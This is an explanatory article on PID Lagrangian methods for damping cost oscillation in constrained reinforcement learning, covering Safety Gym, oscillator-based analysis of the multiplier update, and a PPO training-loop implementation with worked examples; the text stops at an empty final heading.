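# PID Lagrangian methods for damping constraint oscillation in safe reinforcement learning

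## Constrained reinforcement learning and why the cost oscillates

PID Lagrangian methods are safe reinforcement learning methods that train an agent to collect as much reward as it can while keeping some measured harm under a limit. They fix a defect in one of the field's most common algorithms, where the harm tends to swing above and below the limit during training instead of settling at it. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced the swings to the rule that adjusts the penalty on harm. Their remedy uses a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, one of the most widely used tools in control engineering.

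### Policies, costs and limits

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. It chooses actions according to its policy, π, which in deep reinforcement learning is a neural network that outputs a probability for each possible action. A complete run is called an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. Some formulations shrink later rewards by a discount factor. The goal is to find a policy with the highest expected return, J(π).

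Training alternates between what Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calls exploration and updating. The agent first runs its current policy to gather episodes. The algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters to make actions that led to high returns more likely. All the data come from running a half-trained policy, so any harm it does actually occurs, in the simulator or outside it.

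To limit that harm, the designer adds a second signal, the cost, which might be 1 whenever a robot touches an obstacle and 0 otherwise. The expected total cost per episode under policy π is J_C(π). A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a reinforcement learning problem with a reward, a cost and a cost limit d, in which the task is to maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d. Because J_C is an expectation, single episodes can exceed the limit even when the policy satisfies it.

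One way to discourage cost is to subtract a fixed penalty for it from the reward. A designer can usually state how much harm is tolerable, but no formula turns that limit into the right penalty weight before training starts. Achiam tried fixed penalties with a simulated four-legged "ant" that earned reward for running in a circle and incurred cost outside a safe zone. With a weight of 1, the ant incurred massive costs, and with a weight of 5, it avoided cost but never learned to earn any reward.

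The weaker way to meet the limit is to require only that the final policy satisfy J_C ≤ d. Stooke and colleagues aim for the stronger requirement that every policy satisfy it, from the first iteration to the latest. The weaker requirement may well be enough for an agent that learns in a simulator, but a robot that learns on real hardware wears out its joints or hits things during training.

Researchers score algorithms differently depending on which requirement they have in mind. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many benchmark studies compare the return and cost of the final policy, although Achiam and Amodei had also proposed measuring the average cost over all of training. Achiam defends that average but concedes that a run with large swings in cost can have the same average as a steady one. Stooke and colleagues instead add up only the cost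 above the limit, so periods below the limit cannot offset violations.

### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Most of the evidence on PID Lagrangian methods comes from one family of simulated robot tasks. OpenAI released the first suite in November 2019 and presented it in *Safety Gym* (2019) as a way to measure progress towards agents that respect safety constraints while training. In the accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei expected some training to move from simulators to the real world, because situations such as human-AI interaction are hard to simulate.

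Safety Gym has three robots. Point slides around a plane, Car steers with two independently driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs with twelve joints. Each robot can face three tasks: reach a series of goal positions (Goal), press whichever button is highlighted (Button), or push a box to a target (Push). The obstacles include hazards (forbidden patches of floor), fragile vases, rigid pillars and moving objects called gremlins. Level 0 of each task has no unsafe elements, level 1 has some and level 2 has many. Levels 1 and 2 together give 18 constrained environments. Each environment's name combines the robot, task and level. In DoggoButton1, for example, the four-legged robot must press the right buttons while avoiding hazards, gremlins and wrong buttons.

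An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the simulator reshuffles the layout at the start of each one, so the agent cannot memorise a safe route. Each step with an unsafe interaction adds 1 to the episode's cost. A limit of 25, which Achiam used throughout his benchmark runs, allows unsafe interactions on 2.5% of steps on average, while a limit of 200 allows them on 20%. The experimenter picks the limit, and Stooke and colleagues used anything from 10, at the start of some PointGoal1 runs, to 200 in DoggoButton1, so a reported cost means little without its limit.

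*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is the successor to Safety Gym. It uses the MuJoCo physics simulator directly, whereas Safety Gym depended on mujoco-py, an interface to MuJoCo that lost support after 2021. The newer suite keeps the three robots and three tasks and adds two more robots (a racecar and an ant), tasks such as running under a speed limit, and environments with several agents or with camera images as the only input. Ji and colleagues also changed the physical parameters of Point and Car to stop them shaking excessively, so scores for those robots may not be exactly comparable across the two suites.

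### The Lagrangian and its multiplier

The standard way to solve a CMDP folds the constraint into the objective. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0,

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, acts as a price on cost. The algorithm looks for the policy that maximises L when λ takes the value that minimises it. If a policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive and a large enough λ makes L as low as one likes, so no such policy can win. If a policy respects the limit, the minimum over λ is simply J(π). The policy that comes out on top is thus the best one within the limit.

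In practice the algorithm takes small steps on both variables. The policy moves in the direction that increases J − λJ_C. The derivative of L with respect to λ is −(J_C − d), so a downhill step on λ gives

λ ← (λ + K_I(J_C − d))₊

The subscript plus sign means that a negative result becomes zero, K_I is the step size, and the violation is Δ = J_C − d. Each iteration of this integral-only update adds K_I Δ to the multiplier λ, which is in effect a running total of past violations. Without the floor at zero, a long stretch under the limit would push λ far below zero, and the first violations after that would only bring it back to zero.

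The update is simple but does well against more elaborate methods. Achiam combined it with two standard policy-gradient algorithms, PPO and TRPO, to form PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian. Averaged over the 18 Safety Gym environments, PPO-Lagrangian finished training with 2.6% of unconstrained PPO's constraint violation and 24% of its return. Constrained Policy Optimization, which solves for a new penalty at every update, finished with 59% of the violation and 78% of the return. The runs were hand-tuned and used three random seeds per environment, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the gap in violation is very wide.

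*Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this update, with average power consumption as the cost and both lower and upper bounds on λ.

It also comes with a guarantee, but only on the average violation. Each update raises λ by at least K_IΔ, because the floor at zero can only lift the result. Summing over K updates shows that the average violation is at most (λ_K − λ_0)/(K_I K), where λ_0 and λ_K are the first and last multipliers. If λ stays bounded, this bound shrinks to zero as training goes on. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) proves a bound of this form for noisy cost measurements, and also shows that the policy meets the limit at any fixed point of the average update. But a run that spends half its iterations at a cost of 240 and half at 160 meets a limit of 200 on average while exceeding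 it half the time.

### One turn of the cycle

The integral-only update tends to produce roughly this kind of run. Suppose, for illustration, that the limit is 200, K_I is 0.001, and the policy has found a high-reward but careless behaviour that costs 240 per episode. Each iteration adds 0.04 to λ. At first this hardly changes anything, and the violations continue while λ accumulates. After 25 iterations λ has grown by 1, the penalty on cost outweighs the reward from carelessness, and the policy begins to change.

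When the cost falls to 200, the violation is zero, so the update leaves λ at its peak. The penalty that built up over 25 iterations of violation keeps pushing the cost down, to 180 and then to 160. The policy is now more cautious than the limit requires and gives up reward unnecessarily. λ falls only in proportion to how far the cost is below the limit, so losing the 1 it gained takes another 25 iterations at 160. λ is still falling when it becomes low enough for the policy to take risks again, so it ends up too low. The cost then rises past 200 with little penalty to stop it, and the cycle repeats.

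Part of this pattern also appears outside robotics. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) tunes a language model for helpfulness under a limit on harmfulness. The multiplier rose while the model's cost exceeded the threshold and fell once the cost dropped below it. The tuning took only 20 steps, too few to show whether this rise and fall would have repeated.

The cost can start oscillating again after it has settled if the agent learns something new. In Achiam's experiments with the ant, the integral-only method roughly satisfied the constraint until around iteration 350, when the ant learned to run. The value of λ needed to enforce the constraint then rose suddenly, and the method adjusted λ too slowly to keep up.

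### A quarter of a cycle behind

Stooke and colleagues plotted cost and λ for a run in DoggoButton1 with a cost limit of 200. Both oscillated throughout training, and λ lagged the cost by about 90 degrees, or a quarter of a cycle.

The update rule causes this phase lag. λ rises as long as the cost is above the limit, fastest when the cost peaks, so λ doesn't peak until the cost has fallen back to the limit, the midpoint of its swing. If the violation is A sin(ωt), integrating it makes λ a constant minus (K_I A/ω) cos(ωt), which lags the violation by a quarter-cycle.

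The lag in λ does more damage because the policy also changes in small steps. A high λ therefore mainly determines how fast the cost falls, not how low it is. The cost is falling fastest as it crosses the limit, so it overshoots. Together, the delays in the multiplier and the policy produce oscillation, as Platt and Barr showed for constrained optimisation in 1988.

Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation, or overshoot that was slow to settle, in most Safety Gym environments. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats oscillation as intrinsic to methods that alternate between updating the policy and the multiplier, and finds that it gets worse when a neural network supplies a separate multiplier for each state. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) attributes oscillation to the same lag,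 and adds that the relation between λ and cost drifts as the policy changes.

### Why not just change the step size?

A small K_I makes the first half of the cycle longer. If K_I were 0.0001 instead of 0.001 in the example above, λ would take 250 iterations instead of 25 to rise by 1 at a cost of 240, and the agent would break the limit in all of them. Achiam compared step sizes of 0.001 and 0.01 in his experiments and found that the larger one worked better.

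The convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods in reinforcement learning relied on the multiplier λ changing more slowly than the policy. This assumption makes the mathematics tractable because the policy has time to become nearly optimal for the current λ before λ changes much, so one can analyse λ as if the policy were always fully adapted to it. The proofs establish where training ends up, but they put no useful limit on how many unsafe policies come first. Stooke and colleagues point out that a slow multiplier implies there may be many. They left proving convergence without the assumption to future work.

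A large K_I reduces the cost oscillations, but in the experiments of Stooke and colleagues, a very large value made λ swing between extremes and the agent earned less reward. Starting λ at a high value has a similar drawback. Achiam tried 1,000 in the simpler environments, which kept the policy within the limit but substantially reduced its return.

### Proportional, integral and derivative control

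The integral-only update is familiar to control engineers. Suppose a car with its cruise control set to 100 km/h starts up a long hill. A controller that responds only to the accumulated shortfall in speed opens the throttle gradually as the car slows down. When the car returns to 100 km/h, the throttle is still wide open, so the car overshoots, and the controller eases off only after a period of excess speed.

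A proportional term adds throttle in proportion to the current speed gap. It responds as soon as the car drops to 95 and fades as the car recovers, which removes much of the overshoot. Alone, it would leave the car permanently a little slow on the hill, because it adds throttle only while there is a gap. The integral term removes that remaining error by holding the throttle open after the gap has closed. The derivative term responds to how fast the speed is changing, so it can act when the car begins to slow, before the gap grows large.

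The general formula adds the three together:

control = K_P × (present error) + K_I × (accumulated error) + K_D × (rate of change of error)

In safe reinforcement learning, the limit d corresponds to the set speed, the measured cost to the speedometer reading, and λ to the throttle, except that raising λ pushes the cost down. The error is the violation Δ. With K_P and K_D at zero, the formula reduces to the integral-only update. When Stooke and colleagues made both gains positive, the oscillation died down in the same DoggoButton1 task at the same limit.

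## What the proportional and derivative terms do to the dynamics

A quarter-cycle lag explains why the cost oscillates, but predicting how fast the oscillation decays and how much a given gain helps requires an equation of motion. Platt and Barr derived one for the integral-only update in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, and Stooke and colleagues extended it to the proportional and derivative terms.

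### Training as a mass on a spring

Let x be the list of policy parameters and f(x) the quantity to minimise, which for a reinforcement learning agent is minus the expected return. Let g(x) be the violation, so that g = 0 means the cost sits exactly at the limit. The analysis treats the limit as an equality and replaces training iterations with continuous time. A dot marks a rate of change, and two dots an acceleration. Gradient descent on f + λg, together with the integral-only update, becomes

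ẋ = −∇f − λ∇g

λ̇ = K_I g

The gradient ∇g points in the direction in which the cost rises fastest, so the first equation moves the parameters downhill on f and, with weight λ, downhill on the cost.

Differentiating the first equation gives the acceleration of x. The gradients change as x moves, at rates ∇²f ẋ and ∇²g ẋ, where ∇² denotes the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes curvature. The multiplier changes at the rate K_I g. Hence

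ẍ = −∇²f ẋ − λ∇²g ẋ − K_I g∇g

or, with the velocity terms collected,

ẍ + Aẋ + K_I g∇g = 0, where A = ∇²f + λ∇²g.

This is the equation of a mass on a spring with friction. The last term on the left is the spring force, which pulls x back towards the limit, and K_I sets its stiffness. The damping matrix A supplies the friction. No gain in the integral-only update adds friction directly, so the damping depends on the curvature of the objective and the constraint.

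Platt and Barr proved convergence by tracking the energy of the mass, which is ½|ẋ|² + ½K_I g² in the notation used here. Its rate of change is −ẋᵀAẋ. If A is positive definite, meaning that ẋᵀAẋ is positive for every nonzero velocity, the energy decreases until x stops moving with g = 0, provided x and λ stay bounded. A convex quadratic objective with linear constraints meets this condition. A neural network policy may not meet it, because its objective can curve downwards in some directions.

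Oscillations can persist even in small problems. In one example, Platt and Barr decoded a noisy signal into a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in every row and column. The objective was linear, so it had no curvature and contributed nothing to A, and the oscillations never died down.

### The proportional term adds friction

With a proportional term, λ equals K_I times the accumulated violation plus K_P g. Its rate of change is then K_I g + K_P ġ, and the chain rule gives ġ = ∇gᵀẋ. Putting this into the acceleration yields

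ẍ + (A + K_P∇g∇gᵀ)ẋ + K_I g∇g = 0.

The proportional term adds K_P∇g∇gᵀ to the damping matrix and leaves the spring unchanged. For any direction v, vᵀ∇g∇gᵀv = (∇gᵀv)² ≥ 0, so ∇g∇gᵀ is positive semi-definite. Adding it can increase the friction in a direction but never reduce it.

The energy now changes at the rate −ẋᵀAẋ − K_P ġ². The extra energy loss depends only on how fast the cost is changing. Parameter movements that don't change the cost meet no extra friction, so in this model the agent can keep increasing its reward at the same cost. The resting point stays the same because g and ġ are both zero there.

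K_P cannot add damping along the constraint surface, because g is constant there. This hardly matters near a well-behaved constrained minimum, because f + λg already curves upwards along the surface and only the direction across it can lack damping.

### Is this just a quadratic penalty?

An older method for damping the oscillation adds ½c g² to the objective, which penalizes large violations disproportionately. Hestenes and Powell introduced it in 1969, and the resulting objective, f + λg + ½c g², is called the augmented Lagrangian. Platt and Barr used it on their decoding problem, where c = 0.2 stopped the oscillation for both 5-by-5 and 20-by-20 matrices, and any value from 0.02 to 2.0 worked.

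The penalty pushes x with a force of −c g∇g. Differentiating that force produces two additions to the damping matrix:

A_penalty = A + c∇g∇gᵀ + c g∇²g.

The first added term is the friction that K_P provides. The second, c g∇²g, can be harmful because, when the cost is above the limit, it reduces damping in directions where g curves downwards. Stooke and colleagues argued that their proportional term appeared to give the benefit without this complication, and without changing the objective or the policy's update rule.

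The claim about the Hessian doesn't really hold up. The λ inside A is the whole multiplier, including its proportional part. If ξ stands for the integral part, then λ = ξ + K_P g, and

A = ∇²f + ξ∇²g + K_P g∇²g.

A already contains the term that seemed to be missing. In the penalty method the multiplier is ξ alone, so the two damping matrices are identical when c = K_P. Centorrino, Hoteit and colleagues (2026) proved in *A Unified Control-Theoretic Framework for Saddle-Point Dynamics in Constrained Optimization* that, in continuous time, x follows the same path under both methods, which differ only in how they track the multiplier.

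Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, had already found this equivalence between proportional-integral control and the augmented Lagrangian method for discrete steps. The equivalence is exact for equality constraints. For inequality constraints, they proved that the two methods converge to the same set of points, though not necessarily along the same path. The result also provides a previously missing proof that the proportional-integral update can converge to local solutions that the integral-only update cannot reach.

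A larger K_P reduces oscillation but can make the problem ill-conditioned, meaning very steep across the constraint and shallow along it. Steps small enough to be stable in the steep direction then make slow progress in the shallow one. The equivalence assumes a single gradient step on the policy for each update of λ, but Stooke and colleagues made eight passes over each batch of data before updating λ again, so the guarantees don't transfer directly to their algorithm.

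The proportional term still has the practical advantage of changing only how the Lagrange multiplier is computed, so the policy's training code can stay the same.

### The derivative term adds mass

The derivative term adds K_D ġ to λ, and so K_D g̈ to the rate of change of λ. Differentiating ġ = ∇gᵀẋ once more gives

g̈ = ∇gᵀẍ + ẋᵀ∇²g ẋ.

The first piece contains the acceleration, so it joins the ẍ already in the equation. With I as the identity matrix, the full PID dynamics are

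Bẍ + (A + K_P∇g∇gᵀ)ẋ + (K_I g + K_D ẋᵀ∇²g ẋ)∇g = 0, where B = I + K_D∇g∇gᵀ.

Multiplying through by B⁻¹ isolates ẍ and applies B⁻¹ to both the damping and the spring force. B stretches the component along ∇g by a factor of 1 + K_D|∇g|² and leaves perpendicular components unchanged. B⁻¹ shrinks the component along ∇g by the same factor, so both the damping and the spring force act more weakly on motion that changes the cost.

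In the mechanical picture, K_D adds mass to x, but only for movements that change the cost. A heavier mass on the same spring, with the same friction, overshoots further and takes longer to settle. With a linear constraint, the derivative term adds ½K_D ġ² to the energy but does not change the dissipation rate, ẋᵀAẋ + K_P ġ².

The remaining piece, K_D ẋᵀ∇²g ẋ, depends on curvature and grows with the square of the speed. If the cost curves upwards along the direction of travel, this term pushes the cost down, which reinforces the restoring force when the cost is above the limit. If the cost curves downwards, the term pushes the cost up and opposes the restoring force above the limit. Stooke and colleagues described the derivative method as predictive for this reason, and warned that it may be prone to instability.

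The instability doesn't arise in simple problems. Centorrino and colleagues proved that x and λ converge exponentially for any positive K_I and any non-negative K_P and K_D, if f is smooth and strongly convex (it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount everywhere) and the constraints are linear and independent. But the rate they could guarantee falls as K_D grows, as expected if K_D acts like added mass. In their simulation of a ten-variable quadratic problem with two constraints, a larger K_D could also slow convergence.

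### An example with one parameter

A single parameter is enough to show all three effects. The numbers here are an illustration and come from none of the papers. Let f = ½ax² with the constraint x = d, so that x is both the parameter and the cost. Then ∇f = ax and ∇g = 1, and neither the constraint's curvature nor any matrix appears:

(1 + K_D)ẍ + (a + K_P)ẋ + K_I(x − d) = 0.

Overshoot depends on the damping ratio, ζ = (a + K_P) / (2√(K_I(1 + K_D))). If x starts at rest away from d and ζ is below 1, it overshoots d by exp(−πζ/√(1 − ζ²)) times the initial gap. At ζ = 1, there is no overshoot.

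In the table, a = 0.2 and K_I = 1. The third column gives the overshoot from rest, as a share of the initial gap. The fourth gives the result if the integral part of λ starts every run at the same value, the one that would hold x still without a proportional term.

| K_P | K_D | Overshoot from rest | Overshoot with the same initial integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 1 | 0 | 9.5% | 19% |
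| 1.8 | 0 | 0% | 8% |
| 1 | 1 | 23% | 31% |

With no proportional term, x passes the limit by 73% of the gap, swings back past it by 53%, and keeps oscillating for many cycles. Setting K_P = 1 removes most of this oscillation. K_P = 1.8 gives critical damping (ζ = 1), which agrees with a formula that *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) derives for the one-parameter case.

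The fourth column shows that the absence of overshoot depends on how the run starts. If the integral doesn't initially compensate for the proportional term, that term immediately pushes x towards the limit, and x is still moving when it gets there. The benefit of K_P is then smaller but still large, and K_D = 1 makes the overshoot worse in both columns.

Raising K_P too far can slow the response. Starting from rest, x closes 63% of the gap in a little over two units of time with K_P = 1.8, but takes about ten with K_P = 9.8.

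If the objective's curvature term a were −0.2 in this example, the integral-only swings would grow instead of shrinking. Any K_P above 0.2 would make the total friction positive, and the swings would die out.

### Why a derivative term can still help

This evidence suggests leaving K_D at zero for the derivative term in the equations. Stooke and colleagues' algorithm uses a different term that responds only when the cost rises, so it adds no extra mass while a policy is coming down from a violation. The algorithm also keeps the integral from falling below zero.

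These two changes matter most when the cost approaches the limit from below. Suppose that reward pulls the cost upwards at a steady speed r, and K_P = 0. Without a derivative term, λ stays at zero until the cost crosses the limit at full speed. With one, λ equals K_D times the current speed while the cost is still legal. The speed then satisfies ẋ = r − K_D ẋ, so it drops to r/(1 + K_D). Once the cost crosses the limit, the integral builds up as usual, and the equation puts the peak violation at

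r / √(K_I(1 + K_D)).

Setting K_D = 1 lowers the peak by 29%, and K_D = 3 halves it. Derivative gain worsened the overshoot in the table, but here it reduces it because it slows the cost's rise before the spring force begins to act. In their Safety Gym runs, Stooke and colleagues also saw derivative control slow the approach to the limit and remove overshoot.

The formula also explains why raising K_I reduced the swings in those experiments, even though K_I adds no friction. A higher K_I acts like a stiffer spring, which stops a rising cost sooner and so lowers the peak without adding damping.

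A positive K_P weakens the derivative term's early response to rising cost, because the proportional term is negative below the limit. For example, when the integral is zero and the cost is 40 below the limit but rising by 10 per iteration, λ is positive only if K_D is more than four times K_P. This weaker response may well be desirable, since a cost that far below the limit is not yet a problem.

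There may be another reason to use a derivative term. Control engineers usually expect it to add damping, and in a robot arm it does, because the motor sets a force and a response to speed then works like friction. In the equations above λ sets the speed of x directly, so the usual intuition fails. Many neural networks, however, train with optimisers such as Adam, which have momentum and keep moving for a while in the old direction when λ changes. The simplest way to include this is to give x some inertia m of its own in the one-parameter example:

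m x⃛ + (1 + K_D)ẍ + (a + K_P)ẋ + K_I(x − d) = 0.

The three dots mark the rate of change of acceleration. The swings die out only if (1 + K_D)(a + K_P) is greater than mK_I, so K_D now helps keep the system stable. With m = 1, K_P = 1 and the other values as before, raising K_D from 0 to 1 increases the decay rate of the swings from 0.05 to 0.18. Without the inertia, the same change cut the rate from 0.6 to 0.3. Whether a derivative term strengthens or weakens the damping therefore depends on how slowly the policy responds, which nobody knows exactly for a deep network.

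Centorrino and colleagues also found a case where K_D helped. They added bounded noise to the constraint in a small two-variable problem, with K_P = 15 and K_I = 100. At their chosen step size, the method failed to converge without a derivative term, and raising K_D from 0.1 to 10.1 reduced the overshoot and brought the result closer to the solution. This is probably because x moves too fast for the step size when the gains are this high, and the mass added by K_D slows it down. But too large a K_D can slow x too much. As K_D grows without bound, x can move only along the constraint surface, which does not help a policy that is still some way from the limit.

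### From the oscillator to a training run

The oscillator describes an equality constraint, but a cost limit is an inequality. Platt and Barr converted the inequality g ≤ 0 into the equality g + z² = 0 by adding a slack variable z. Reinforcement learning code generally keeps the inequality and prevents λ from falling below zero. While λ is zero, it doesn't respond to small changes in cost, so the spring force and the friction from K_P both vanish, and any damping has to come from the curvature of the objective, ∇²f.

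Centorrino, Hoteit and colleagues (2026), in *SPPID*, analysed a multiplier λ with a floor. The integral part decays towards zero whenever λ is at the floor, which prevents it from building up a large negative value (integrator windup). They proved exponential convergence for strongly convex problems with linear inequality constraints. But they applied the derivative term only to equality constraints, so their proof doesn't cover a full PID controller on a cost limit, which is an inequality. They describe the 2020 update as heuristic.

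The equations also omit noise. They use the exact cost, while the algorithm estimates it from the few episodes that finish in each batch. This hurts the derivative term most, because the difference between two independent estimates has twice the variance of either one, while the true change between iterations may be tiny. Stooke and colleagues smoothed the proportional and derivative signals and measured the change in cost over 15 iterations instead of one. Both remedies delay the controller's response, and the oscillator model doesn't include that delay.

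The policy is the hardest part to model. For x, we can calculate the friction from the formula and find that K_P = 1.8 is critical. For a deep network, A is an enormous matrix that changes throughout training and may have negative eigenvalues, and the gradient estimates are noisy. Stooke and colleagues left a more rigorous analysis of the new terms and the choice of gains to future work, and set the gains in their own experiments by hand.

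## Writing the PID update into a training loop

A PID Lagrangian requires no model of the policy. Stooke and colleagues treat the policy update as an unknown function that takes the current parameters and λ and returns new parameters. The controller uses only the measured cost and the limit d, so the same few lines of code fit almost any policy-gradient algorithm. Stooke and colleagues added them to PPO, and the result is known in libraries as CPPO-PID.

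### One iteration from start to finish

Before training, the program sets the integral I and the previous cost J_prev to zero. Every iteration then follows the same steps:

1. Run the current policy and record a batch of states, actions, rewards and costs.
2. Average the total cost of the episodes that ended in this batch. This average is the estimate of J_C.
3. Compute the violation, Δ = J_C − d.
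4. Compute the rise in cost, ∂ = (J_C − J_prev)₊.
5. Update the integral, I ← (I + Δ)₊.
6. Set the multiplier, λ = (K_PΔ + K_I·I + K_D∂)₊.
7. Store J_C as J_prev for the next iteration.
8. Update the critics, which are the networks that predict future reward and cost, and update the policy with λ as the weight on cost.

In the original experiments, each batch held 128 steps from each of 104 copies of the environment, or 13,312 steps in all. A Safety Gym episode lasts 1,000 steps, so each one spans about eight iterations, and about 13 end per iteration on average. The estimate of J_C therefore mixes the behaviour of several successive policies and lags slightly behind the newest one. A smaller batch may contain no finished episode. The program then has no new estimate and should skip the controller update for that iteration, because reusing the old value would add the same violation to I twice.

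The controller uses undiscounted episode costs, which the fixed episode length makes possible, so J_C and d are in the same units.

### What the floors at zero do

The floor on λ prevents negative values, which would reward the agent for incurring constraint cost. The PID sum can be negative even when I is positive, because K_PΔ is negative whenever the cost is below the limit.

The integral I needs its own floor at zero, because the floor on λ does not stop I from falling. Suppose d = 25, K_P = 0.1 and K_I = 0.01, and the policy spends 100 iterations at a cost of 15. Without its own floor, I would reach −1,000. If the cost then jumped to 45 and stayed there, the proportional term would contribute 2, but the integral term would start near −10. λ would therefore stay at zero for the first 40 iterations of the violation. With the floor, I starts from zero and λ is at least 2.2 in the first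 iteration after the jump.

The integral I can also grow too large when the program caps λ. If the cost stays above the limit after λ reaches its cap, say 50, I keeps growing and then takes a long time to come back down once the cost falls below the limit. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026), a PPO variant that adds a penalty for uncertain cost predictions, caps λ at 50 and stops updating the integral whenever λ is at a bound and the error would push it past that bound.

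The floor on ∂ makes the derivative term one-sided. Without it, a fall in cost from 45 to 35 would subtract 1 from λ at K_D = 0.1, even though the policy is still well over the limit of 25. The floor also biases ∂ upward under noise, because it removes only the downward errors. If the difference between successive measurements is just Gaussian noise with standard deviation s, ∂ averages about 0.4s even though the true cost is flat. The integral can offset this bias over time, but reducing the noise in ∂ is clearly better.

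The derivative term ∂ is computed from the cost instead of the violation. The two derivatives are equal while the cost limit d is fixed, but if the experimenter lowers d during training, the violation jumps, and a derivative based on it would respond as if the cost had risen.

### A trace by hand

A six-iteration example shows how the terms combine. It uses made-up costs and gains, has no smoothing, and doesn't come from any of the papers. The cost limit is 25, and the gains are K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0.1. The last column shows the integral-only update with the same K_I.

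| Iteration | Cost | Δ | I | ∂ | λ, PID | λ, integral-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | −5 | 0 | 20 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 40 | 15 | 15 | 20 | 3.65 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 45 | 20 | 35 | 5 | 2.85 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 35 | 10 | 45 | 0 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 24 | −1 | 44 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 20 | −5 | 39 | 0 | 0 | 0.39 |

In iteration 2, for example, λ is 0.1 × 15 + 0.01 × 15 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.65.

The cost peaks in iteration 3. The PID multiplier peaks in iteration 2, when the cost is rising fastest, and the integral-only multiplier peaks in iteration 4, the last iteration above the limit. By iteration 6, the cost is back at 20 and the PID penalty is gone, while the integral-only penalty is still at 87% of its peak.

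With K_D = 0, λ would be 0, 1.65, 2.35, 1.45, 0.34 and 0, and would peak at the same time as the cost. The proportional term thus removes the delay, and the derivative term makes λ peak before the cost does.

The sizes of the two multipliers aren't very informative. PID gives larger values here only because K_P and K_D are ten times K_I. The costs are also fixed in advance, whereas in training a larger λ would have lowered them.

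The λ of 1.50 in iteration 1 is an artefact of starting J_prev at zero. The cost is below the limit and hasn't risen, but the program computes a rise of 20. Setting J_prev to the first measured cost before computing ∂, or leaving out the derivative term in the first iteration, makes the first λ zero and doesn't change the other rows.

### Why λ is recomputed and not incremented

The PID update computes λ from K_PΔ + K_I·I + K_D∂ at each iteration, without adding the old λ. Adding this sum to the old λ, by analogy with the integral-only update, produces a different controller. K_P becomes an integral gain because adding K_PΔ at every iteration accumulates the violations. K_I then multiplies a sum of sums, which responds even later. The one-sided ∂ can only increase λ, so its responses to noise accumulate.

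On the costs in the table, the incremented version gives 1.50, 5.15, 8.00, 9.45, 9.79 and 9.68. Its output peaks in iteration 5, after the cost has fallen below the limit, so it lags the cost by more than the integral-only update it was meant to improve on.

Hou and colleagues' update has this incremented form, but with a two-sided derivative. Adding K_D times each change in the error to λ amounts to adding K_D times the current error, apart from clipping and the starting value. In their rule, K_D therefore acts as a proportional gain and K_P as an integral gain. With the costs and gains in the table, their rule makes λ peak in iteration 4, the same as the integral-only update. It can still damp oscillation through K_D, but gains tuned for one form will not suit the other.

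The code in OmniSafe (2023), an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, recomputes λ from the three PID terms. The formula on OmniSafe's documentation page, *Lagrange Multiplier*, instead adds those terms to the old λ, so anyone reimplementing the method from that page would get the wrong controller.

A correct incremental version does exist. It adds the change in each term:

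λ ← λ + K_P(Δ − Δ_prev) + K_IΔ + K_D(∂ − ∂_prev).

The incremental version matches the recomputed version until a value hits its floor. Suppose λ is zero and the cost rises from 10 to 20, still below the limit of 25. Without the derivative term, the incremental version adds 0.1 × 10 − 0.01 × 5 to λ, raising it to 0.95. The recomputed version gives 0.1 × (−5), which the floor raises to zero. The results differ because λ in the incremental version no longer reflects how far below the limit the cost was.

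Recomputing λ at each update also separates the quick and slow parts of the response. When the cost settles at the limit, Δ and ∂ are both zero and λ = K_I·I. The integral holds the long-run weight on cost, while the other two terms affect λ temporarily without changing I. To start training from a chosen multiplier λ_0, one has to set I to λ_0/K_I, because the next update would overwrite a value written directly into λ.

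### Separate critics for reward and cost

PPO evaluates actions using advantages rather than raw returns. An advantage estimates how much better an action turned out than the average action in the same state, and a critic supplies the baseline for that comparison. Some earlier Lagrangian algorithms trained a single critic on reward minus λ times cost.

A single critic works poorly when λ changes fast. If the agent can expect 10 more reward and 4 more cost from a state, raising λ from 1.50 to 3.65, as in the table, lowers that state's combined value from 4 to −4.6. The value of every other state with some future cost changes too, and the critic has to relearn them all. Achiam warns that it may not catch up quickly enough. The advantages would then be wrong while the controller is correcting a violation.

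With separate critics, one predicts the 10 and the other predicts the 4, and neither prediction depends on λ. The program combines them only when it updates the policy, with the newest λ:

A = A_R − λA_C,

where A_R and A_C are the reward and cost advantages. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that this combined advantage turns PPO into a constrained algorithm with few changes to the code. Both critics still have to follow the policy as it changes, but they no longer have to follow the multiplier as well. They need not be separate networks. In the original experiments, both shared parameters with the policy.

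Stooke and colleagues gave the cost its own clipped objective instead of combining the reward and cost advantages first. PPO clips the ratio between the new and old probabilities of an action, here to within 0.1 of 1. For reward, it uses the smaller of the clipped and unclipped estimates to avoid overstating an improvement. For cost, the larger estimate is the cautious one, so *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026), another Lagrangian method built on PPO, takes the maximum. Copying the reward code with its minimum would understate the cost of a policy change.

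### Dividing the objective by 1 + λ

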